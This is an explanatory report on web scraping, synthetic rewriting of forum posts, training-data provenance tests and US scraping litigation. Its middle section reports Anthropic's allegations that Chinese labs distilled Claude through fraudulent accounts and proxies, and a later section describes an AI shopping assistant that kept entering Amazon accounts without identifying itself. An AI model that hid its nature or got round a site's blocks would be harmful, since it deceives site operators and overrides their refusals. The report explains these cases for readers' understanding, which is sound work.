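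Some synthetic data is made without using anyone's pages. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solved olympiad geometry problems in 2024, was trained on 100 million program-generated examples. A publisher can also have a model rewrite its own archive, and a developer can start with openly licensed text such as the Common Pile. So readers can't tell from the word "synthetic" in a dataset's description whether any site objected to the use of its pages. A later section covers what the law requires developers to disclose about synthetic data.

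### Ines's post becomes a synthetic document

Ines's post could also reach a more careful developer that never buys from scraping vendors. In July 2025, two months after the forum refused AI crawlers, an archive crawler that obeys robots.txt saves the thread from the ad-funded site that copied it. In 2026 the developer takes the page from the archive, finds no rule against AI crawlers in the copying site's robots.txt, and passes the text to its rephraser.

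Suppose Ines had written that her dad had been awake at three every night since starting donepezil, a dementia drug, and that things were much better now that he took it at breakfast. The rephraser turns this into a question about whether donepezil can disturb sleep, and an answer that it can and that some carers see fewer broken nights with a morning dose. The dataset's documentation lists the result as "synthetic, question and answer, English".

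| Fact | Ines's post | The copy | The rewritten document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Ines's | Ines's | The model's |
| Web address | The forum's | The copying site's | None |
| Forum's refusal | In its robots.txt | Missing | Missing |
| Date | 4 March 2025 | Perhaps the date of copying | Date of rewriting, if anyone noted it |
| Author | Ines's username | Perhaps | None |
| Father's village | Yes | Yes | Gone |
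| Number of families behind the claim | One | One | "Some carers" |
| Advice about the drug | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ines may be glad that the new version leaves out the village. Rewriting removes personal details that a filter for email addresses would miss, and it makes the trained model less likely to repeat anyone's words. But the new version also omits the author's name and makes one family's experience read like a general observation, and readers cannot go back to the thread to see whether a nurse replied that it was a bad idea.

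The developer could have kept more of this record. Its software has both the page and its address when it rewrites the page, and storing an 80-character address with a 3,000-character document adds less than 3% to the document's size. In this case the address would be the copying site's, which wouldn't help the forum much. The developer could better check for refusals earlier, when it groups near-identical pages to remove duplicates. If the archive also holds the forum's own page from March, the group would contain both addresses, and the developer could drop the whole group if the owner of any site in it has refused. This check wouldn't work after rewriting, because the two versions would no longer match.

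Developers can reasonably defend the finished document. Copyright protects Ines's wording, none of which appears in the new version, but it doesn't protect the fact that donepezil can disturb sleep. A person could read the forum, learn the same thing and print it in a leaflet without asking anyone.

The forum can answer that it refused a use of its pages, whoever owns the facts in them. The developer had to copy the original to rewrite it, so the refused page still went through its computers, including the village and the email address. A tidy answer about donepezil also competes with the forum for the next worried carer, probably more directly than the rambling original would. The argument about facts therefore defends what the dataset contains much better than it defends how the developer got the page. In this example, the developer at least didn't know that the forum had refused, whereas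 the vendor that reached the forum through a stranger's television knew or could have known.

### Tests of origin that survive rewriting

If the forum suspected that a model had learned from its threads, it could search the training data for long strings of identical words, but few developers give access to that data. Such a search can find an original thread that the developer included alongside its rewrite, but it won't find the rewrite, because the wording has changed.

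Membership inference instead tests the model, by measuring how well it predicts a passage and comparing the result with a baseline. This works because a model predicts text it trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. Researchers often score such tests by the probability that they rank a passage from the training data above one from outside it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many comparison models to make the method as strong as possible, but its score stayed below 0.7 under realistic conditions. Those tests used the exact training text. If a page was rewritten before training, the model never saw the original wording, so the tester would have to guess the rewritten version.

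Site owners can also plant text in advance. A later section describes how Reddit used a marked post to follow its content into an AI product. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether planted text can reveal training by inserting made-up sequences into books and training a model on them. When a 100-token trap appeared 1,000 times, the detection score reached about 0.75. A deduplication filter might remove that much repetition, and a model rephrasing the text would probably drop the strange sequences.

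An invented fact is more likely to survive rewriting. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) added documents about things that don't exist to training data, then asked the trained models questions about them. The models had learned the false details, and the test needed only ordinary access to a chatbot. The study did not test rewriting, but a good rewriter ought to preserve such details. RePro, for example, rewards its rephraser for keeping a page's meaning. The drawback is that the site has to publish falsehoods. A carers' forum could invent a care home that nobody will look for, but it couldn't responsibly invent a drug dose.

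Statistical watermarks are the best-studied of these methods. In the scheme from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), a secret key and the previous token pick out part of the model's vocabulary as "green" each time the model is about to choose a token, and software nudges it towards the green choices. Someone with the key can then count them. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step and a text has T tokens, of which G are green, the evidence is

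z = (G − T/4) / √(3T/16)

which measures how many standard deviations the count lies above chance. An ordinary text of 200 tokens has about 50 green ones. A watermarked text with 100 scores 8.2, which chance would practically never produce. Now suppose a rewriter replaces most of the words and leaves 60. The score falls to 1.6, and about one ordinary text in 20 would do as well. With 2,000 tokens rewritten the same way, 600 are green where chance predicts 500, and the score is back up to 5.2.

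A watermark can survive rewriting if there is enough text. In a follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that about 800 tokens of human-paraphrased text were enough on average to detect the watermark at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. Watermarks can also pass into a model trained on watermarked text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues detected this with high confidence when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

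None of this helps Ines, who typed her post herself. A company that sells model output can watermark everything it produces, but to mark its pages, the forum would have to put its members' words through a model before publishing them, and the members might dislike that as much as scraping.

### Distillation, and what Anthropic alleges

In distillation, a developer sends a teacher model a large number of questions or tasks, saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, and trains a student model to produce similar answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, trained small models on the output of its R1 model and lets others do the same (林, 2026, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*).

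The student can pick up some of what the teacher learned from the web without the student's developer fetching any pages. If the teacher was trained on the carers' forum in 2024, its answers on dementia may pass on some of what it learned there, and the student's developer could still truthfully say it had never crawled the site.

The dispute in 2026 was about whether the teacher model's owner had agreed to this use of its output. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June it told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million more, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. By September,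 Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs, and it gave exchange counts for five of them in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
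| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly got access through resellers that open accounts with false identities and stolen cards. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba used residential proxies, so some households may well have relayed these requests without knowing.

Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of forwarding almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, passing off Claude's replies as those of its own Kimi model, and keeping at least some of the exchanges for training. One customer's requests contained internal code and working login details from several Chinese companies. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that it was forwarding their requests. It could describe the customers' work because the requests had reached its own servers,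 which the customers hadn't agreed to either.

Other users' conversations reached the labs through resellers. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, drawing on a report by the think tank ChinaTalk, describes resellers that offer Chinese developers cheap access to American models, log what the developers type and sell the logs. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another of the seven labs, trained on transcripts bought this way. Like the developer who bought Ines's post, a buyer of such logs has only the seller's word about who agreed.

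### Replies, and the charge of hypocrisy

Moonshot declined to comment on the September accusations, and DeepSeek had not replied to a request sent outside office hours, according to 林's account of Bloomberg's reporting. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the June letter, according to Euronext. China's government answered more fully. In July, after American officials accused Moonshot of copying US models to build Kimi K3, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the claims lacked "any actual evidence" and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). On 8 September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, named six Chinese companies in an advisory. The ministry replied the next day that distillation was a neutral and common technique (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations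 on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that outside researchers also had doubts, some citing the lack of evidence and others the model's own technical innovations. Anthropic based its February attributions on IP addresses, account metadata, payment patterns and tips from other companies, most of which outsiders can't check. Anthropic also competes with these labs and favours export controls against China. Its count of exchanges doesn't measure how much the rival models improved as a result. Still, the ministry's general defence of distillation, a technique Anthropic itself calls legitimate, doesn't answer the more specific charge about fake accounts and stolen cards.

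Many critics objected to an AI company making this complaint. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, discussed it alongside Anthropic's agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and a separate dispute over scraping Reddit. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* records the same objection, that AI developers treat training on other people's copyrighted work as fair use but protest when others train on theirs.

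Anthropic's best answer is that it objects to how the labs gained access. It defines illicit distillation as an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to extract a model's capabilities without authorisation. But if "a model's capabilities" is replaced with "a website's text", the definition also fits a scraper that uses household connections to reach a site that has refused it. It doesn't fit Anthropic's own declared crawler, which stopped at robots.txt bans in both tests described earlier, though those tests didn't cover data the company collected by other means. If fake accounts and proxies make it wrong to copy Claude's answers, the carers' forum has a similar complaint against the vendor that disguised its scraper as a reader at home.

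The forum has far weaker ways to enforce its refusal than Anthropic, which can ban accounts, show users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full version, and require customers it finds suspicious to prove who they are. If the forum asked every visitor for identity documents, it would turn away most of the carers it exists for.

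## From hiQ to Bright Data: suing over the scraping of public pages

A site owner who cannot keep scrapers out can sue the ones it identifies. The United States has no statute specifically on scraping public web pages, so site owners have relied on older law, mainly the tort of trespass, the federal hacking statute and contract. They have seldom sued for copyright infringement, because people who post on a platform usually keep the copyright in what they write. Most of the leading cases come from the federal trial court for the Northern District of California and the appeals court above it, the Ninth Circuit.

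### Trespass to a server

In 1999 Bidder's Edge ran a website that let people compare auctions on many sites at once. Its crawler sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day. eBay blocked 169 IP addresses it thought the crawler was using, but Bidder's Edge kept crawling through proxy servers. eBay sued for trespass to chattels, an old tort that protects movable property from interference. In 2000 a federal judge ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling the site while the case went on. The crawler made only about 1.5% of the requests eBay received, but the judge reasoned that if it were allowed to continue, other crawlers would follow, and together they could slow the site or bring it down.

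*Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) made that reasoning much harder to use in California. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent thousands of Intel's employees emails criticising the company. The state's Supreme Court held that interfering with a computer is a trespass only if it impairs the machine or deprives the owner of its use for a substantial time. It also did not count Intel's spending on trying to stop the emails as an injury, since any owner could then create an injury by paying to prevent one. *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data* (McCarthy, 2025) dates the turn towards hacking and contract claims to this decision.

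### hiQ and the hacking statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it unlawful to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or by exceeding the access one is allowed. Victims can sue under it, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. The Act does not define authorisation, so courts had to decide whether a website can withdraw one visitor's permission to see pages it shows to everyone else.

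hiQ Labs scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. In 2017 LinkedIn demanded that it stop and began blocking its software. hiQ sued, and Judge Edward Chen granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order, requiring LinkedIn to let it back in. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2019.

Two years later, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant had not violated the CFAA when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for work. The Court reasoned that liability depends on whether a person may enter that part of a computer at all, whatever their reason. It then told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider hiQ's case. In 2022 the appeals court reached the same result as before, reasoning that a public profile has no access restriction, since anyone with a browser can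 open it.

That ruling was preliminary, so hiQ only had to raise serious questions about the CFAA, and the ruling did not protect anyone who scraped pages behind a login. hiQ then lost on a different claim, breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, which bans scraping. It had accepted the agreement when it used LinkedIn's services for its own business. In November 2022 Chen ruled that hiQ had broken the agreement by scraping and by hiring people who viewed profiles through fake accounts. hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment the next month.

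### Meta and the logged-out visitor

Chen also heard Meta's suit against Bright Data, the proxy company whose code runs in television apps. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Meta v. Bright Data Ruling Has Important Implications for Webscraping Activities*, Bright Data had opened Facebook and Instagram accounts for purposes such as marketing and agreed to the terms of both. Those terms restrict scraping or resale, so to that extent the case looked like hiQ.

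Meta had no evidence, however, that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. It argued that this made no difference, because anyone who visits Facebook uses its physical infrastructure and so falls under its terms (Farella Braun + Martel, *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection*). In January 2024 Chen rejected this argument and granted Bright Data summary judgment, a decision without a trial. He read the terms as covering what people did as account holders, and held that a company reading public pages while logged out is in the same position as a stranger who never signed up. Bright Data had therefore not broken the terms, either while it had accounts or after it closed them. Meta dropped the case in February.

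Chen was interpreting Meta's wording, so another site could write broader terms that claim to bind anyone who views a page. American courts generally enforce such terms only against visitors who knew about them or had clear notice. A company that has received a lawyer's letter about the terms would find it hard to argue that it didn't know about them.

### X: a contract that copyright law overrides

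X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, argued that Bright Data had agreed to its terms by registering an account, and again simply by viewing the site. It did not allege that Bright Data had scraped through an account. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint in May 2024. His order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* treats a scraper's use of a site's servers and its copying and sale of the data as separate grievances, which sites often combine.

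The server claims failed because X recited the legal test for harm without alleging facts to support it. Alsup noted that a scraper may burden a server less than a browser does, because it can fetch one item where a browser loads dozens.

The copying claims failed because federal copyright law overrides conflicting state law, including contract law. X's users own their posts and give X a non-exclusive licence, which does not include a right to stop other people copying. Alsup found that X was trying to obtain that right through its terms. The terms took the decision about copying away from the users. They also barred fair use, the copying that American law permits without the owner's consent, and restricted the use of facts that Congress had left free for everyone. Alsup observed that X, which sells access to the same data, was content for others to copy its users' posts "so long as it gets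 paid".

In November 2024, after X provided more detail, *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (Alsup, 2024) let the server claims proceed. According to X, scrapers account for only 3–5% of its traffic overall, but for 10–20% at times and 99% of requests to some parts of the site. They also request old material that X must fetch from slower storage. X said it was spending over $100 million a year on extra capacity and still had intermittent failures. Scrapers' share of X's traffic is not much larger than Bidder's Edge's share of eBay's in 1999. But if X's account is right, its servers, unlike eBay's, actually failed, which meets the test from *Intel v. Hamidi*.

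Bright Data's use of proxies counted against it in this second round. X limits how much each IP address can view, and it alleged that Bright Data got round the limits by using millions of addresses and switching to a new one whenever X blocked the last. Alsup held that X could plausibly call this deceptive under California's unfair competition law. In May, he had written that rate limits and bot tests did not make public posts any less public. The two positions are compatible, because a public page can be collected by deceptive means, but they give proxy users far less legal protection than the May ruling seemed to.

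Alsup again dismissed the claims over copying. He explained that a historian who collects quotations and facts at great expense cannot stop another historian from reusing them, and that the same applies to a website.

The case never reached trial. X had added a hacking claim and a claim that Bright Data had bypassed its technical protections, which is also the theory behind the SerpApi lawsuits in the next section. Bright Data countersued under antitrust law, and Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025) reports that most of Bright Data's claims survived, including the allegation that X restricted scraping to favour Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. In June 2025 the two sides told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, so no appeals court reviewed Alsup's copyright ruling.

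### Who "accesses" a site when an AI agent does

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders when asked. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out and had tried to block it. Perplexity kept letting the assistant into Amazon accounts, and the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent.

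Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a site can revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords with that company. The trial judge accepted this argument and barred the assistant from Amazon on 9 March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit set the order aside on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) summarises the court's reasoning. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the user who accessed Amazon, through their own computer. The judges were also wary of exposing ordinary users to criminal liability, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to California's computer-access statute.

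The court limited its decision to the CFAA and California's statute, and to the evidence before it. It did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under tort law, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for AI agents. The court left the decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case returned to the trial judge.

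A year earlier, Perplexity had similarly told Cloudflare that its chatbot fetched pages on behalf of its users. The ruling gives that argument some support, but the chatbot's requests came from Perplexity's own servers or a hired cloud browser, not from the user's machine. The ruling helps a company gathering training data even less, because no user has asked for the pages and the company is plainly the one seeking access.

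Proxy sellers fall somewhere in between. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat RMG, a company whose software let ticket brokers buy up seats. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG also relayed the brokers' purchase requests through its own IP addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. He asks whether Ticketmaster would now have to pursue only the brokers. A residential proxy company could likewise argue that its customers do the accessing. But it does a good deal more than Perplexity did, because it receives every request at its own gateway and chooses which household will carry it. The panel's reasoning gives courts reason to look closely at that kind of help, and Goldman expects inconsistent results.

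### Reddit and Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had copied Reddit's posts to train Claude. It sued for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition, but not for copyright infringement. In July Anthropic moved the case to federal court, which alone can hear copyright suits, arguing that Reddit was really complaining about copying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* reports that Anthropic called Reddit's claims "mere labels" that did not change the substance of the suit.

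The choice between a copyright claim and a contract claim matters because fair use, which has helped AI companies in cases about books, is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract.

Judge Trina Thompson sent Reddit's case against Anthropic back to state court in an order entered on 30 March 2026. Copyright law overrides a state claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the right asserted is equivalent to one that copyright grants. Thompson agreed with Anthropic that Reddit's discussions probably meet the first condition, but found that every claim rested on something other than copying, such as "contractual restrictions on the method and purpose of access", strain on Reddit's servers, promises to users about privacy, or misstatements by Anthropic.

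Thompson also wrote that Reddit's user agreement binds both companies. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that this reads like a finding of fact but rests on Reddit's allegations, and the case has not reached the stage where Anthropic must rebut them. When the two sides argued the motion, a lawyer for Anthropic had called the contract "an allegation of a bargain". The lawyer agreed, however, that Reddit's terms let bots onto the site but forbid scraping.

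The order decides which court hears the case, and any doubt about federal jurisdiction counted in Reddit's favour. Anthropic can presumably still argue in the state court that copyright law overrides some of Reddit's claims, as it overrode X's. Reddit, like X, depends on its users' posts, and its main grievance is that Anthropic used them to train a model without paying. On Alsup's approach, a contract claim over the copying would probably fail, but claims about server load or broken promises would survive if Reddit can prove harm. Until a higher court chooses between the two approaches, a platform has good reason to describe its case as one about access rather than copying.

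### What "logged out and public" meant for proxy users

After Meta's defeat, the safest way to scrape was to collect only pages visible without logging in. Sites limit how much logged-out visitors can see, usually by IP address, which gave scrapers a reason to use proxies. If a site allows each address 100 pages a day, a scraper needs 10,000 addresses to collect a million pages in a day. At the average visit size in the Duke University logs, those pages would total 82 gigabytes and cost between $40 and $400 at the advertised prices for residential proxies.

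The vendor that took Ines's post from the carers' forum worked this way. The forum could try each of these legal theories if it identified the vendor.

| Theory | What the forum would have to show | Its difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trespass | The vendor impaired its server | Fetching one thread costs almost nothing |
| Hacking statute | The vendor had no authorisation | Anyone with a browser could read the thread, and LinkedIn's blocks did not help it against hiQ |
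| Contract | The vendor accepted the forum's terms | The vendor has no account, and may never have opened the page with the terms |
| Contract, if the vendor did have an account | The terms forbid copying | Copyright law may override them, because Ines owns the post |
| Unfair competition | The vendor used deception | The false user agent and borrowed address help, but the forum must also show that it lost money or property |

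The forum would have a stronger case against a vendor that copied the whole archive in one night and crashed the server. But proxies spread the requests across thousands of home internet connections, and other scrapers may be active at the same time, so it could be hard to show that the vendor caused the crash. Even X, with far greater resources, could only allege that Bright Data was a "substantial source" of its scraping traffic.

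None of these theories depends on whether the television's owner agreed to carry the request. Chen and Alsup would have had no reason to rule differently whether every household in Bright Data's network had accepted a clear consent screen or none had. X complained that the changing addresses deceived it. The households were not parties, and nobody asked the court to consider them.

The people who wrote the posts took no part in the case either, although Alsup's ruling on copyright depended on their rights. The ruling leaves Ines free to license her post to anyone or to refuse, but the forum cannot refuse on her behalf by contract. She would have to enforce her own refusal against a vendor she has never heard of. Her father has no copyright in her account of his illness. X argued on its users' behalf that it could not honour their requests for deletion once someone had scraped their posts.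 Alsup answered that this was a reason to bring a privacy claim, which X had not done.

### Who should control public pages

The strongest judicial statement for open access comes from hiQ's case, in which the Ninth Circuit warned that platforms might create "information monopolies" if they could decide who may collect data that they do not own and already show to the public. LinkedIn and X both fit this description, since each had commercial uses for the data it was trying to keep from others. Amazon's motives were mixed as well. Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt, argues in Masnick and Moody's *Perplexity stories* that Amazon's store is designed to make people buy more than they came for, and that an assistant that buys only what the user asked for defeats this design.

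Researchers and journalists need the same access as commercial rivals. Alsup's order cites ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom that scraped a county jail's daily records to follow how inmates moved through the system. X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had used scraped data in articles critical of the platform, and a judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, according to National Law Review's *X Corp Loses Battle Over Public Data Access*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute backed Perplexity in the Amazon appeal, fearing that a broad hacking law would deter this kind of work. Few such groups could afford to litigate as Bright Data did. hiQ still had to pay after winning the argument about hacking that made it famous. McCarthy notes that a site can get an injunction if just one of its legal theories succeeds, so the scraper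 usually has to defeat them all.

Site owners answer that somebody has to pay for the servers, and that an operator should be able to refuse a visitor without waiting for a crash. Goldman accepts that operators need some legal power to fend off hostile traffic, but predicts that they will claim more than they need. Goldman also worries about a web where people must check each site's terms before they can safely visit.

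The monopoly argument is much weaker against the carers' forum than against X. The forum sells no data and has no rival to exclude, and its members write about their relatives' illnesses. Yet the same rule applies to both, and the forum's surest legal protection is to put its threads behind a login. Scrapers would then have to accept its terms or bypass the login, but carers searching for help would no longer find the threads. X says it has shown most of its content only to logged-in users since July 2023, so a journalist who wants to collect posts there must now open an account and accept a ban on scraping.

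## Reddit and Google against SerpApi: bypassing bot detection

Reddit keeps its threads public so that readers can find them through search engines, and it tries to block scrapers without requiring a login. Its main legal tool against scraping through Google has been section 1201 of the US Copyright Act. Google has also used section 1201, and both companies have sued SerpApi, a small firm that runs automated Google searches for its customers and sells them the results. According to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026), SerpApi has about 42 staff, and its customers include Nvidia, Uber, Adobe and Perplexity.

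### What section 1201 forbids

Congress added section 1201 in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), when film and music companies feared that digital copies would be easy to pirate. Encrypting a DVD would do little to protect it if anyone could legally sell software that removed the encryption.

The section protects access controls, which are measures that normally require a person to apply information or a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach a copyrighted work. For a DVD, the information is a decryption key that licensed players hold. Circumventing a control means bypassing, removing or disabling it without the owner's authority.

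Section 1201(a)(1)(A) forbids circumvention, and Section 1201(a)(2) forbids selling or offering tools and services designed or marketed for it. Section 1201(b) forbids selling tools that defeat copy controls, which limit what people can do with a work once they have it.

A person can break these rules without infringing anyone's copyright, although some appeals courts require a connection between the violation and infringement. Anyone injured by a violation may sue, and a winning plaintiff can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention instead of proving its losses.

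### Three billion results pages

In October 2025 Reddit sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two proxy companies, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, in the federal court in Manhattan. Reddit had already licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) alleges that SerpApi and the two proxy companies knew it would refuse them, so they took its posts from Google's results pages instead. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* (2025) reports that Reddit also alleges Perplexity bought the data from at least one of them.

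Google protects its search results with SearchGuard, which it introduced in January 2025. SearchGuard gives a visitor's browser a small program to run or a puzzle to solve, and withholds the results from software that fails. Reddit says SerpApi gets past it with proxies, false user agents and a feature called "ludicrous speed".

Suppose someone asks Perplexity's chatbot which walking boots last longest. Reddit alleges that Perplexity runs a query through SerpApi's tool, which collects Google's results page. Perplexity then allegedly stores the snippets of Reddit posts from that page in a database that its chatbot draws on for answers. Because this is retrieval, Reddit's case against Perplexity does not depend on anyone having trained a model on the posts.

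Reddit alleges that the three scraping companies collected almost three billion results pages containing its text, links, images or videos in two weeks of July 2025. At the minimum of $200 per page, the damages would come to nearly $600 billion. No court is likely to award that much, and a page that shows only a link to Reddit may contain nothing that copyright protects. But Novaknown puts SerpApi's revenue at only "a few million dollars", so even a small fraction of those damages would be more than it could pay.

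Reddit also tested Perplexity with what it calls "the digital equivalent of marked bills". It published a test post that, by its account, only Google's crawler could reach, and within hours Perplexity's chatbot could repeat the contents. If only Google's crawler could reach the post, Perplexity must have got it from Google's results, either directly or through a supplier. The test does not identify any supplier or show how the results were taken despite SearchGuard. Cloudflare also tested Perplexity, but on domains that no search engine had indexed, so in that case the content probably came from the sites themselves.

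### A notice and a lock

SerpApi and Perplexity asked the court to dismiss Reddit's case, and on 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of it continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so Reddit still has to prove them.

Another judge of the same court, Sidney Stein, had already ruled on robots.txt when he dismissed a claim against OpenAI on 15 December 2025. Ziff Davis, an online publisher suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, had argued that OpenAI also broke section 1201 by crawling pages that the publisher's robots.txt disallowed. According to Search Engine Journal, Stein held that Ziff Davis had not plausibly alleged that the file effectively controls access, or that OpenAI had circumvented it. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) describes this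 as the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation.

The result fits the text of the robots.txt standard, which specifies that the rules are not a form of access authorization. A crawler that never downloads the file still receives the page, so it has nothing to bypass.

SearchGuard withholds the page only from software. SerpApi and Perplexity argued that a measure cannot control access to something that any person with a browser may read. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, a law firm's summary of the ruling, reports that Engelmayer disagreed because SearchGuard separates people from automated visitors. Engelmayer compared it to a front door that recognises residents' faces and stays shut for everyone else.

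The comparison to a front door is a little generous to Reddit, because a front door keeps out nearly everybody, whereas SearchGuard admits any human who wants to search. Still, the statutory test is whether a visitor must go through some process to reach the work, and a visitor to Google does. After hiQ's case, a public page may therefore be open to scrapers under the hacking statute but closed to them under section 1201 if its owner installs a test for bots.

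On Stein's reasoning, the carers' forum cannot use section 1201 to enforce its refusal in robots.txt. Its block on data-centre addresses is closer to SearchGuard because it withholds the page, but it checks where a request comes from, which is only a rough guide to whether a person sent it. If a court accepted the block as an access control, the vendor that used a television's address to reach Ines's post would have bypassed it, whether or not the television's owner had agreed.

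### Suing over other people's posts

Reddit, like X, holds only a non-exclusive licence to what its users write. SerpApi argued that only copyright owners can sue under section 1201.

Engelmayer rejected this argument because the statute lets "any person injured" sue. Reddit had plausibly alleged that it lost income, since other AI companies had bought licences but Perplexity had no reason to while SerpApi could supply the same posts. Reddit also owns the tens of thousands of posts and comments that it wrote itself, though these are fewer than one in 10,000 of the billions on the site. The judge also accepted that the scraping could harm Reddit's reputation with its users.

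SerpApi argued that the snippets on a results page are too short for copyright to protect. Engelmayer replied that the rule against protecting short phrases covers names, titles and slogans of up to four words, and that at least some Reddit snippets are several sentences long.

The ruling may give Reddit much of what X could not get by contract. Copyright law overrode X's copying claims, but it cannot override a claim under Section 1201, which is part of federal copyright law. Copyright law did override two of Reddit's state-law claims, which Engelmayer considered to be essentially about copying.

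| Claim | What Reddit alleged | Result on 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1201(a)(1)(A) | SerpApi and Perplexity bypassed SearchGuard | Continues |
| Section 1201(a)(2) | SerpApi sold a tool for bypassing it | Continues |
| Section 1201(b) | SerpApi sold a tool for defeating a copy control | Dismissed, because SearchGuard does not limit what people do with a page once they have it |
| Unfair competition and unjust enrichment | The defendants profited unfairly from Reddit's data | Dismissed, because copyright law overrides both claims |
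| Civil conspiracy | The defendants agreed to circumvent SearchGuard | Continues |

### On whose authority

A measure counts as an access control only if it operates with the copyright owner's authority. The copyright in most Reddit posts belongs to the people who wrote them, and Google did not consult them about SearchGuard. In an April brief, Reddit (2026) argued that copyright holders do not need to help design or run a measure, and that Reddit had in any case authorised SearchGuard.

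Engelmayer accepted that a series of agreements could give Google the copyright owners' authority for SearchGuard. Users license their posts to Reddit when they accept its user agreement. Reddit's agreement with Google then restricts how Google may use the posts and requires protection against unauthorised access. The judge thought it enough that the owners had broadly authorised controls on access, even if nobody had approved SearchGuard by name. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Pixel Envy's *SerpApi's Motion to Dismiss Reddit Lawsuit Fails*, he considered it impractical to expect partners to rewrite their licences whenever one of them adopts new security. On this reasoning, even users who joined Reddit years before Google installed SearchGuard in 2025 helped to authorise it.

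Google sued SerpApi in California in December 2025. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google complained that SerpApi takes material Google licenses from others, such as images, and resells it. Google also said that it honours websites' instructions about crawling, while scrapers like SerpApi override them. This is a reasonable point, since a site that admits Google's crawler has not agreed to supply SerpApi's customers.

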